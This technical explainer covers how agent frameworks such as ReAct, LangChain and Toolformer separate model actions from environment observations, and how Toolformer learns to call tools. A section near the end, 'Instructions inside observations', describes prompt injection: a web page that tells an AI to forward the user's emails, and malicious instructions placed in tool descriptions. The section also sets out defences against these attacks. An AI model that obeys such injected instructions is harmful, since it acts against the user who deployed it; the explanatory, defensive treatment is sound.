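# Separate action and observation sections in language model prompts, and whether they produce an agent

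## What are actions and observations for a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. The pieces, which engineers call tokens, are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that really did come next in an enormous body of writing. After "I went to the", to borrow an example from Sumers, Yao and colleagues' *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), both "market" and "beach" are reasonable continuations, and the model spreads its probability over these and many others. To produce text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, write the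 probability of a whole text $W$ as a product of such steps:

$$p(W)=\prod_{j=0}^{n}p(w_j\mid w_{<j})$$

Here $w_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before position $j$. The formula doesn't record whether a user typed a token, the model sampled it or another program inserted it. The model also keeps no information between calls, as Sumers and colleagues point out, so anything that influences the next token must be in the text the model receives, its context.

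A model on its own can therefore describe opening a fridge but can't open one. Lambert writes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, "The model's only power is emitting tokens". A program around the model, part of what engineers call the scaffold, does the rest. The model generates text until it has written a request in an agreed form; the program parses the request, executes it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In Lambert's example, a user asks for π to 50 digits. Instead of reciting them and perhaps getting some wrong, the model writes a short piece of code, an interpreter runs it, and the program adds the digits to the context.

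The code in this example is an action, which is text that the model writes and outside software executes. The digits are an observation, which is text that the environment returns and the model does not choose. The environment is whatever executes the actions and returns the observations, such as an interpreter, a search engine, a robot in a kitchen or a text game. Many systems also have the model write thoughts, which are notes for its own later use and change nothing outside the context. A trajectory is the whole sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

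Software can execute only text that it recognises, and early systems handled this in different ways. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a model a text-only web browser and a short list of commands, such as searching, clicking on a link, finding a phrase, quoting a passage and scrolling. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up a step and did nothing. SayCan, the robot system that Ahn and colleagues built at Google, uses a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", so the model never writes its actions freely. The language model supplies the probability of each description as the next step of the plan, and a second model, the value function, estimates from the robot's camera image how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and executes the skill with the highest product.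 A step that sounds natural but is currently impossible, such as picking up an apple in a room without one, scores low.

### The agent and its environment

Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had a notation for this kind of exchange long before anyone applied it to language models. They call whatever selects the actions an agent; whether a language model in a loop deserves the word in any richer sense is a separate matter. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets the exchange out as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, meaning its actual condition. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and selects an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, which gives rise to a new observation:

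$$s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The agent never receives $s_t$ itself. It has the history of the exchange,

$$h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t),$$

and a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action in the light of that history. This rule is the policy, $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. It depends on the task as well, but for a language model the task is simply more text at the top of the context.

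A language model needs no extra machinery to serve as a policy. An action is a string of tokens $u_1,\dots,u_k$, and the product rule above already gives its probability:

$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(u_i\mid h_t,u_{<i})$$

Next-token prediction is a policy at any point in the text where an action belongs. The policy may be poor, because whether the probable next words are also useful depends on the training and the context.

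A game about household chores illustrates the difference between state and observation. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text game in which an agent does chores by typing commands. *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ReAct prompt, used this game as a test. In one of its worked examples, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The first observation lists the furniture (thirteen cabinets, a fridge, a dining table, a sink and more) but none of the objects in or on it. In a thought, the agent lists the likely places for the lettuce and proposes to start with the fridge. Its action is "go to fridge 1", and the next observation is "The fridge 1 is closed."

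At that moment the state includes a cup, an egg and two potatoes behind the fridge door. The observation includes none of them. Only the next action, "open fridge 1", brings them into the text, and there is no lettuce among them. The lettuce turns up on the dining table, where it had been from the start. The search did not change the lettuce's position in any way; it changed what the history allows the agent to infer about it. Zhu gives the rule for an ideal reasoner, which is Bayes' rule applied at each step. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to a state $s$ after its last action but before it sees the result. Once the observation $o$ arrives, the new probability is

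$$b'(s)=\frac{p(o\mid s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{r}p(o\mid r)\,b(r)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible states $r$ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the lettuce is initially equally likely to be in the fridge, on the table or in the sink. Seeing the closed fridge door doesn't change these probabilities, because the agent would see a closed door wherever the lettuce was. Seeing no lettuce inside the fridge lowers the fridge's probability from one third to zero and raises the other two to one half each.

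The latest observation is rarely enough to act on. In ALFWorld, it covers only the effect of the last action and the agent's current location, so Shridhar and colleagues had to build two memory mechanisms into their agent. If a language model's context holds the full history, it includes the earlier search of the fridge. But the scaffold determines how much of $h_t$ the model receives. In WebGPT, every step began with a fresh context, and the only memory of earlier steps was a written summary.

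Environments also differ in how much of their state is hidden from the model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) distinguishes web search, where the conversation contains the state, from a terminal or an operating system, which has an internal state that changes with each action. An observation can also be uninformative or wrong. ALFWorld responds to a failed command with "Nothing happens" and gives no reason, and a robot's success detector may report a success that did not occur.

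### Two kinds of text in one sequence

Once the model has written "open fridge 1", the same weights that produced the action also assign probabilities to what follows: that the fridge is open, that there is an egg in it, that there is a lettuce in it. Unless the software stops the generation at this point, the model can run on and write an observation of its own. Zhu splits the joint probability of an action and its result in a way that makes the position clear (the task is again left implicit):

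$$p(a_t,o_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the policy and the second is a prediction about the environment. For a language model, both are next-token prediction and the same weights can produce both, but their roles are very different. Sampling an action determines what the action is, while sampling an observation only produces a guess about the fridge, however fluent the text, and doesn't change anything in the kitchen.

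Even if the software always inserts the real observation, a model can still draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same action can justify different conclusions depending on who chose it. Suppose a model has learned from records of people who knew where the lettuce was. In those records, a walk to the fridge is excellent evidence that the lettuce is in the fridge, so a model predicting such a record is right to expect it there. But if the model itself sampled "go to fridge 1" without that knowledge, the action is no evidence of where the lettuce is. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for drawing the old conclusion anyway. Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which are values that the system set itself and that therefore carry no information about hidden causes.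 However, the tokens are identical in the two cases. Labels such as "Action" and "Observation" put the difference into the text, but the labels are also just tokens, and they need either training or outside software to have any effect.

### Four ways to get actions from a model

Prompting is the easiest way to get a language model to produce actions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The context contains instructions, a description of the available actions and often a few worked examples, and the model continues the pattern. A prompted loop is a program that repeatedly calls such a model, executes its actions and appends the observations to the context. ReAct and the software library LangChain both supply such loops.

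Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which changes its weights. If the texts are recorded trajectories of people or other models at work, the training raises the log-probability of the recorded actions, $\sum\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$. This method is called behaviour cloning. Developers usually apply a loss mask, which keeps the observations in the context but excludes them from the training loss, because, as Lambert explains, the model should not learn to predict the external system. According to Zhu, the best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the histories in training come from the demonstrators, while the histories in use come from the model's own actions, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the records hardly cover.

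Fine-tuning on observations uses the text that the mask leaves out as the training target. The model learns to predict what the environment returns, $p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, which we call next-observation prediction. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), for example, the model can learn to predict the error message that a web page shows after someone enters an invalid date. The same weights learn this prediction and select the actions.

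Reinforcement learning from outcomes doesn't require recorded examples to imitate. The model attempts a task, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to high rewards. Lambert writes that most of the activity in tool-use training for the leading models of 2026 is in this kind of reinforcement learning.

Several of these methods predate ReAct, and so does the loop itself. Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT by behaviour cloning on about 6,000 human demonstrations, and trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. In January 2022, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* reported that models could write sensible household plans with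 no further training, but that the plans fell short when applied naively in an environment. SayCan addressed this problem with value functions. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it selected a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time, against 67% without the value functions, and completed the task 74% of the time. But the only text added to its model's prompt was the names of the skills already selected, so the prompt did not show when a can had slipped from the gripper. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) added observations to the prompt, such as whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. In a real kitchen this raised the overall success rate from SayCan's 30.8% to 60.4%. Much of the gain came from trials in which people deliberately made skills fail. In those trials SayCan never succeeded on drawer tasks, while the new system succeeded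 44.4% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since a person supplied the object descriptions, and Huang and colleagues also saw models ignore the feedback and propose skills for objects that were not there. Yao and colleagues built ReAct on this closed loop, and let the model write free-form thoughts between an observation and the next action.

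## How does a framework such as ReAct or LangChain keep actions and observations apart?

In a ReAct loop, the program around the model keeps actions and observations apart. It stops the model as soon as the model begins an observation, and inserts the environment's real response instead.

Yao and colleagues fit thoughts into the usual notation for agents with one change. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of actions that the environment can execute, and $\mathcal L$ the set of all possible texts. In ReAct, the policy chooses from both:

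$$\hat{\mathcal A}=\mathcal A\cup\mathcal L$$

Under this definition a thought is an action too, but one with no effect outside the context. If $c_t$ is the context so far and $\hat a_t$ is the model's latest choice, the context grows like this:

$$c_{t+1}=\begin{cases}(c_t,\hat a_t,o_{t+1}) & \text{if } \hat a_t \text{ is executed}\\ (c_t,\hat a_t) & \text{if } \hat a_t \text{ is a thought}\end{cases}$$

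The environment adds an observation after a search but not after a thought, so a thought can help only by changing what the model writes next.

The two sets overlap as strings. "Search[Milhouse]" could also appear inside a thought, and the program executes it only if the label at the start of the line marks it as an action. The set $\mathcal L$ is also unlimited, so learning a policy over it from scratch would be very hard. Yao and colleagues therefore start with Google's PaLM-540B, which already has a strong prior over language, and leave its weights unchanged.

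### One question, step by step

Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions for answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page. Lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser. Finish[answer] ends the attempt. They deliberately made the search weak so that the model has to work out in its thoughts what to look for.

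The program builds a prompt from instructions, six worked examples and the new question, then adds the label "Thought 1:". The model continues with a thought and then an action. In every worked example the next line begins with "Observation 1:", so the model will very probably write that next. The program has set that text as a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as it appears in the output. According to bob798's annotated guide *ReAct 论文注解*, the stop sequence in ReAct's code is a line break followed by "Observation" and the number of the current step.

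A parser, code that searches text for an expected pattern, then extracts the action and its argument. The program runs the search, appends the observation label and the real result, adds "Thought 2:" and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes Finish or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The loop relies on the model beginning to write an observation, because this marks the end of the action, and the stop sequence doesn't make the model any less likely to begin one.

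The question in one of the six worked examples is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. A person wrote the thoughts and actions in the prompt, but the table shortens the example and shows where each part would come from if the loop ran on this question.

| Text | Who writes it |
|:--|:--|
| Instructions, worked examples, the question, "Thought 1:" | People wrote the contents, and the program assembles them |
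| The only thing to find out is where Milhouse's name comes from, so a search for Milhouse is enough. Action 1: Search[Milhouse] | The model |
| Observation 1: Milhouse Mussolini Van Houten is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*. Thought 2: | Wikipedia supplies the sentence, and the program adds both labels |
| This paragraph doesn't explain the name, so the next step is to look up "named after". Action 2: Lookup[named after] | The model |
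| Observation 2: (Result 1 / 1) Milhouse was named after U.S. president Richard Nixon. Thought 3: | Wikipedia supplies the sentence, and the program adds both labels |
| The name comes from Nixon, which answers the question. Action 3: Finish[Richard Nixon] | The model |

Yao and colleagues also wrote a version of this example for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in text before it answers but takes no actions. The statement about Nixon is part of the thought in that version, so a reader can't tell whether it came from an encyclopedia or from the model's weights. The statement follows "Observation 2:" in the ReAct version. Only the program can write there, so the reader knows that the statement came from Wikipedia, though Wikipedia may be wrong.

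Not every task needs a thought before each action. An ALFWorld chore can take more than 50 steps, so the worked examples for that game contain only occasional thoughts, and the model determines when to write one.

### The cost of rereading

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the whole text again each time. Suppose the prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $s$ tokens of thought, action and observation. If nothing is cached, $n$ calls read

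$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(P+(k-1)s\bigr)=nP+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,s$$

tokens in all. With a 1,000-token prompt and 400 tokens per step, ten calls read 10,000 + 18,000 = 28,000 tokens, although the text is only 5,000 tokens long after the tenth step. Twenty calls read 96,000. Caching saves much of this expense, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the text. It doesn't make the text any shorter, though, and a model can take in only a limited amount.

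Goedecke, in *Building LLM-driven agents*, describes hitting that limit in early 2023 with a ReAct agent that turned reported software issues into proposed code changes. Once the prompt reached 8,000 tokens, Goedecke's program deleted all the tool output and kept only the summaries in the thoughts. This saved space but removed the text that the model had not written. Goedecke reports that most failures, other than those that exhausted the prompt, came from an early wrong idea. For example, a badly worded search would return nothing, and the agent would conclude that the file did not exist and almost never reconsider. If the program then deletes the search result, only the mistaken conclusion remains in the context.

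### LangChain's first agents

LangChain made this loop available as a library, so developers did not have to write their own. By LangChain's account, the Python package came out in October 2022, and its first general-purpose agents, based on ReAct, followed in December. The code repository for the ReAct paper, *ReAct Prompting*, recommends LangChain's "zero-shot" ReAct agent to readers who want to try the method on other tasks. Zero-shot means the prompt describes the format but contains no worked examples.

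LangChain's code documentation reproduces this prompt. It opens with a request to answer the questions as well as possible, followed by a list of tools. Each tool is a function that the program can run for the model, such as a web search or a calculator, and has a name and a description. The prompt then gives a template with lines for the question, a thought, an action, the action's input, an observation and the final answer, with a note that the four lines from thought to observation can repeat. It ends with the user's question and the word "Thought:", and the model continues from there.

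The template doesn't specify who writes which line. It describes the observation as "the result of the action" and includes it in the format the model is told to use, so a model that followed the template exactly would write the observations as well. LangChain's code therefore stops generation by default at any new line that begins with "Observation", to avoid hallucination, according to the documentation. Because the stop sequence includes the line break, the model can still use the word in the middle of a thought.

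A second component, the AgentExecutor, runs the loop. LangChain's *Concepts* summarizes it in a few lines of pseudocode. The executor gets an action from the agent and, as long as it is not a final answer, runs it and gets the next action based on the observation. LangChain stores the earlier steps as pairs, each containing an action and its output, so the two cannot get mixed up. But the model receives these pairs as a single string, where the distinction depends on the labels.

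### From typed labels to trained formats

Labels are plain text, so a user's question can contain them too. A test in LangChain's *Handle parsing errors* added the line "Action: Wikipedia" to a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's middle name. The model responded with a thought and an action input but left out the action line, presumably because the question already seemed to contain one. The parser could not find an action and rejected the output.

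Newer models use special tokens for the same purpose as the typed labels. A special token is a vocabulary entry that developers reserve for marking structure, such as the start of a message or of a tool call. The software inserts special tokens directly, and as long as it converts all outside text into ordinary tokens, nobody can create a special token by typing the same characters into a message or a web page.

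A model has to learn what these tokens are for. Wolfe explains in *AI Agents from First Principles* that developers place tool calls directly in the training texts, where the model learns to predict them like any other tokens. Toolformer, an early system of this type, used its own call format. When the trained model writes a call, the program follows the same steps as in ReAct, but the prompt no longer has to demonstrate the format because the model learned it in training.

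Programmers rarely see the special tokens. They send the model a list of messages, each with a role. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, the user role for the person's requests, the assistant role for the model's output and the tool role for observations. A tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identification number. The tool message with the result repeats that number, which links each observation to the action that produced it.

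The blog post *Let's build a tool-using agent*, from Educated Guesswork, shows the text that models actually receive when they are sent such a list of messages. It prints this text using a modified version of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama converts the messages into one long string, in a different format for each model. Mistral's model receives the tool descriptions between two markers and begins its own tool calls with a third. OpenAI's gpt-oss divides its output into named channels for reasoning, tool calls and the reply to the user, which correspond closely to ReAct's thoughts, actions and final answers. The string for Google's Gemma ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, which serves the same purpose as the "Thought:" at the end of LangChain's prompt.

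The same post shows how little the format guarantees. The author gave a small Mistral model a thermometer tool and a heating tool. The thermometer tool was not connected to a thermometer and always returned 25, which the model reported as the temperature of the living room. The heating tool's description listed the room as a required argument, but in one run the model called the tool with no arguments and the program ran it anyway. When the heating tool returned an empty message, the model told the user that it had no access to external tools, although it had just used two. The author fixed this by having the tool return a sentence confirming that the heat was on. A correctly labelled observation can therefore be false or useless, and a small model may not draw the obvious conclusion from its own recorded action.

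### LangChain in 2026

LangChain has since retired its text-based agents. It marks the original zero-shot agent as deprecated from version 0.1.0, and the documentation of the later ReAct version warns that it is not well suited to real applications. *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025) announced a new standard function for building agents, `create_agent`, and said that much of the older code had moved to a separate package.

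The new loop checks for tool calls instead of stopping at an "Observation:" line. According to LangChain's *create_agent*, the program sends the list of messages to the model. If the reply contains tool calls, the program runs the tools, adds each result as a tool message and calls the model again. A reply without tool calls ends the loop. LangChain still describes its agents as following the ReAct pattern. In an example from LangChain's *Agents*, a user wants to find the most popular wireless headphones and check that they are in stock. The model calls a product search, receives five products, calls an inventory check for the first one and tells the user that ten are available.

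LangChain lets developers add their own code, called middleware, at fixed points in this loop. Runkle describes middleware that pauses before a tool runs, so that a person can approve, change or reject the call, and middleware that summarises older messages when the context is nearly full. Other middleware removes email addresses and phone numbers before the model receives the text. Developers can also vary the tools available at each step, for instance by hiding data-deletion tools from users who aren't allowed to use them.

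LangChain now describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", its word for the scaffold. For longer tasks, it offers Deep Agents, a fuller harness that compresses the context automatically and can start other agents for parts of the work. Developers can also adapt a harness to a particular model. For example, in a package released with NVIDIA in July 2026, LangChain adjusted how Deep Agents uses tools and manages context to suit NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

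### Invented observations and broken actions

Without a stop sequence, a model can write an action, invent the observation, draw a conclusion from it and give a final answer in a single call, before any tool has run. LangChain's parser reports an error when the output contains both a usable action and a final answer, which is one sign of this problem. LangChain lets developers turn off stop sequences for models that don't support them, which leaves the parser as the main safeguard. Another approach is to have the model write a specific word when it should wait for a tool's result. In a small ReAct loop in the code that Datasette makes searchable, the model writes "PAUSE" after its action, and the real observation comes next.

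The stop sequence that Goedecke credits with preventing hallucination keeps the model from inventing observations, but the model's thoughts can still be false. In an ALFWorld example from Yao and colleagues, the program kept the model from writing the observations, yet the agent failed because it acted on a false statement in one of its own thoughts. After a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task.

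A model can also name a tool that doesn't exist. Goedecke's agent often tried to list the files in a directory, although it had no tool for this. Adding the tool immediately improved its performance, so a developer can use such errors to find missing tools. LangChain's older code responds to an unknown name with a message that the tool is not valid and a list of the valid ones.

An action that the parser can't read is harder to handle because the program can't determine what to run. In the DiCaprio example, LangChain's executor ended the run with an error by default, but it has a setting that returns the error message to the model as an observation. With this setting on, the model received a message that the action line was missing, wrote a complete action, found the Wikipedia page and answered "Leonardo Wilhelm". This was close, but the question asked only for the middle name.

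The wording of the error message seems to matter. In another run, the developer cut the message to its first 50 characters, losing most of the useful information. The model then searched Wikipedia for "Personal life" and received the article on personal life in general before finding the right page. These are single runs with an older model, so they show only that such things can happen. Structured tool calls should make unreadable actions rarer, but they don't eliminate them. LangChain's current message format has a field, *invalid_tool_calls*, for calls that the software could not parse.

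### Instructions inside observations

The most serious failure, which engineers call prompt injection, can happen when every part of the loop works as intended. The model calls a real tool, the program inserts the real result under the correct role, and the result contains an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page includes an instruction for AI systems to forward the user's emails to a stranger. If the model also has an email tool, it may write that action. The parser will accept it and the program will run it, because it is a valid tool call.

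Educated Guesswork compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent defence, because the instructions, the request and the web page all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and all of them can influence the next token. A role marker indicates where a sentence came from, but the model still has to process the sentence to use it.

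Special tokens can prevent a web page from imitating the end of a tool message and the start of a user message, but the page can still contain an ordinary English request, correctly marked as part of an observation.

A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in an observation. When a model names an unknown tool, LangChain returns an error message that suggests trying one of the others, and the model should do so. A file in a software project may explain how to run the tests, and an agent working on the project needs to follow those instructions. Whether to follow such an instruction depends on what it asks for and how that relates to the user's task, and a section label does not contain this information.

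Developers can train models to rank their sources of instructions, so that the system message takes priority over the user, and the user over anything in a tool message. In outline, they build examples in which a tool message contains a conflicting request, and reward the model for continuing with the original task. Roles make this training possible because the model can learn to respond differently to the same sentence depending on which message it appears in. But training only changes probabilities, so it is weaker than a rule enforced by software. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and can keep trying new ones, including some unlike any training example.

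Tool descriptions can also carry malicious instructions. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic developed, and each service supplies the descriptions of its own tools. Educated Guesswork explains that the program collects these descriptions and passes them to the model without distinguishing where the tools are. The model is supposed to follow a tool's description, so a dishonest service could put instructions there before the agent has taken any action.

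Some protections restrict the model's actions and don't change how it reads the text. Yao and colleagues let their model interact only with Wikipedia and a simulated shop, and gave it no action that could edit an article or buy a real product. LangChain's permission filters work similarly, because a model's call to a deletion tool fails if the program won't run it. Human approval is more flexible, since a person can stop an email to a stranger and allow one to a colleague. But it works only if that person reads each request carefully, which becomes difficult when an agent makes hundreds.

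## How does Toolformer learn to call tools?

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a publicly available language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to write tool calls in the middle of ordinary text. The model could call five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English and a calendar that returns the date.

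After training, the model's text can contain passages like this one:

`400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test`

The call to the calculator is an action and 0.29 is an observation. The model writes everything up to and including the arrow. Generation stops there, as it does at the "Observation" stop sequence in a ReAct loop. The program then inserts the result and the closing bracket, and the model continues.

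The hard part is finding training texts that contain tool calls. Web pages often report percentages, but they almost never include the calculations behind them. WebGPT's developers had collected human demonstrations, which are expensive. Schick and colleagues also objected that the calls people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. In an interview for Arize AI's *Toolformer*, Schick gives the example of Joe Biden's birthplace, which a very large model can probably give from memory but a small one may have to look up. So the researchers had GPT-J write the calls itself, then used its predictions to find out which calls had helped.

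### Writing and running the candidate calls

Schick and colleagues started with part of CCNet, a large collection of web text. For each tool, they wrote a short prompt containing an instruction and a few example texts with calls already inserted. In one example, a call with the question "What other name is Coca-Cola known by?" comes just before the word "Coke". The prompt ends with a new text $\mathbf{x}=x_1,\dots,x_n$, which the model is meant to copy with calls added.

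The researchers did not leave the placement to chance. For every position $i$ in the text they computed the probability that the model would open a call there,

$$p_i=p_M(\text{start of a call}\mid P(\mathbf{x}),x_{1:i-1}),$$

where $P(\mathbf{x})$ is the prompt and $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text copied so far. By default they kept the positions where this probability was above 5%, up to a maximum of five per text, and sampled up to five calls at each. Suitable places for the calculator and the translator were rarer, so for these two tools they dropped the 5% minimum and allowed twenty positions with ten calls each.

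The researchers then ran all the calls. Today's date doesn't help predict a page from 2013, so they had the calendar return the page's date, which they took from the web address where possible. They also removed calls to translate phrases that only appear later in the text. The model could make such calls because its prompt contained the whole text, but it can't look ahead when it writes new text.

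Schick told Arize AI that 90% to 99% of the candidate tool calls, depending on the tool, were useless because they were in the wrong place or requested something irrelevant.

### The filter

A good call, by Toolformer's standard, makes the next few words of the original text easier to predict. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be some text placed in front of $\mathbf{x}$. The weighted loss from position $i$ onwards is

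$$L_i(\mathbf{z})=-\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j\mid\mathbf{z},x_{1:j-1}).$$

It is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that really follow. Write $e(c,r)$ for a call $c$ with its result $r$, and $\varepsilon$ for an empty text. The filter compares two quantities:

$$L_i^{+}=L_i(e(c,r)),\qquad L_i^{-}=\min\bigl(L_i(\varepsilon),\,L_i(e(c,\varepsilon))\bigr)$$

$L_i^{+}$ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. $L_i^{-}$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The call survives if

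$$L_i^{-}-L_i^{+}\ge\tau_f.$$

The threshold $\tau_f$ was 1.0 by default, and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. During this test, the call came at the start of the text rather than at position $i$, because GPT-J had not yet been trained on text with calls in mid-sentence, and the interruption alone would have made its predictions worse.

The minimum in $L_i^{-}$ matters because a question can give away part of its own answer. In a conference presentation, Schick and colleagues use the sentence "Pittsburgh is known as the Steel City." Without a call, the loss on the last three words is 2.5. Adding only the question "What other name is Pittsburgh known by?" lowers it to 2.1, presumably because the question suggests that a nickname is coming. Adding the answer as well lowers it to 0.8. The score is 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3 rather than 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, so it measures only what the tool contributed.

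The weights make sure that a call sits right next to the words it helps with. Before normalisation, the token $t$ places after the call has weight

$$\tilde w_t=\max(0,\,1-0.2t),$$

which gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then zero. These add up to 3, and dividing by 3 gives the final weights. Only the next five tokens count at all.

One of the calls that Schick and colleagues list looks up the length of the Nile. The tool returns "6,853 km", the text continues with "6,853 kilometers," and the score is 2.08. They don't give the probabilities behind the score, so the probabilities and the division into tokens below are invented to show how such a score could arise. The column "without the result" shows the better of the two alternatives.

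| Next token | Weight | Probability without the result | Probability with the result | Contribution to the score |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| , | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 853 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| kilometers | 0.133 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| , | 0.067 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Each contribution is the weight times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With these numbers, $L_i^{-}$ is 2.24 and $L_i^{+}$ is 0.16, so the difference is 2.08, well above the threshold. More than half of the difference comes from "853", the part of the number that a model without the tool would be least likely to predict. A difference of 2.08 means that the weighted geometric mean of the right tokens' probabilities rose about eightfold.

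A calculator call with a score of −0.02 shows the opposite case. The text, from a medical study, says that 85 patients, or 23%, reached a hospital ward alive, and that 65% of them had a heart condition. The model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, is unrelated to the 65% that comes next, and it made the prediction very slightly worse.

The score is a rough measure of usefulness, and it can be too high for useless calls and too low for useful ones. On a page with the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned an irrelevant article about a song from 1971 but still scored 0.92, just below the default threshold. A calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33, although the researchers considered it useful. They suggest that letting some bad calls through teaches the model not to follow every result blindly.

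The filter kept about 61,000 examples with Wikipedia searches and 18,500 with calls to the question-answering tool. It kept only 3,680 with calculations, even at the lower threshold and after processing more than a million documents.

Finally, Schick and colleagues inserted the remaining calls and their results into the original texts at position $i$ and fine-tuned GPT-J on the resulting texts, with at most 25,000 examples per tool. Since the texts were otherwise ordinary web pages, the model should not lose its general abilities. It predicted ordinary text as well as a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on CCNet without any calls.

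### What the tools added

Schick and colleagues tested the model on tasks where at least one tool should help, giving it an instruction but no examples. T-REx has short statements with a missing fact, ASDiv has arithmetic word problems, and WebQS has general questions. Dateset, which they created, has questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

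| Model | T-REx | ASDiv | WebQS | Dateset |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on text without calls | 33.2 | 9.6 | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 34.9 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 |

With its tools, a model about 25 times smaller than GPT-3 beat it on three of these four tests. The third and fourth rows give the fair comparison for the method because they show the same model with and without permission to call tools, and the differences between them are large.

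Toolformer's own contribution to its results varies. On T-REx it sent nearly every question to Atlas, a separate language model that searches a collection of documents and had been fine-tuned on factual questions. The score of 53.5 therefore largely measures Atlas, while Toolformer turned incomplete statements into sensible questions. For WebQS the researchers disabled Atlas because it would have made the task trivial. That left the Wikipedia search, which matches words and often returned poor results, and GPT-3 scored higher than Toolformer without using any tools.

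A stronger model gains less from a weak tool. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Schick and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 7B, a better model of similar size, and found that the Wikipedia search no longer helped. A model can also be too small to benefit from most tools. In tests on the GPT-2 family, models below about 775 million parameters benefited from the Wikipedia search but did roughly as well without the other tools as with them.

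The results also depend on a change to how the program picks tokens. Ordinary greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so a call begins only when its opening marker ranks first. Schick and colleagues instead began a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens ($k=10$). On T-REx, this raised the share of examples with a call from 40.3% to 98.1% and the score from 47.8 to 53.5. On WebQS, the share rose from 8.5% to 100% and the score from 19.3 to 26.3, so almost all of the benefit there disappears with ordinary decoding.

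This somewhat weakens the claim that Toolformer learns *when* to call a tool. The model had learned some selectivity. Under ordinary decoding on T-REx, it scored 44.3 on the examples where it made no call, compared with 34.9 over all examples with calls disabled, so it tended to skip questions it could answer without a tool. But it called tools too rarely, and the decoding rule used to correct this, with $k=10$, removed the selectivity by making it call a tool nearly every time.

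### Better arithmetic without the calculator

The third row of the table shows that, even with calls disabled, Toolformer outscored the copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on text without calls. The method was not designed to produce this result. Toolformer scored 14.8 against 9.6 on ASDiv and 15.0 against 9.3 on MAWPS, another set of arithmetic problems. The gap was smaller on a third set, SVAMP, at 6.3 against 5.0.

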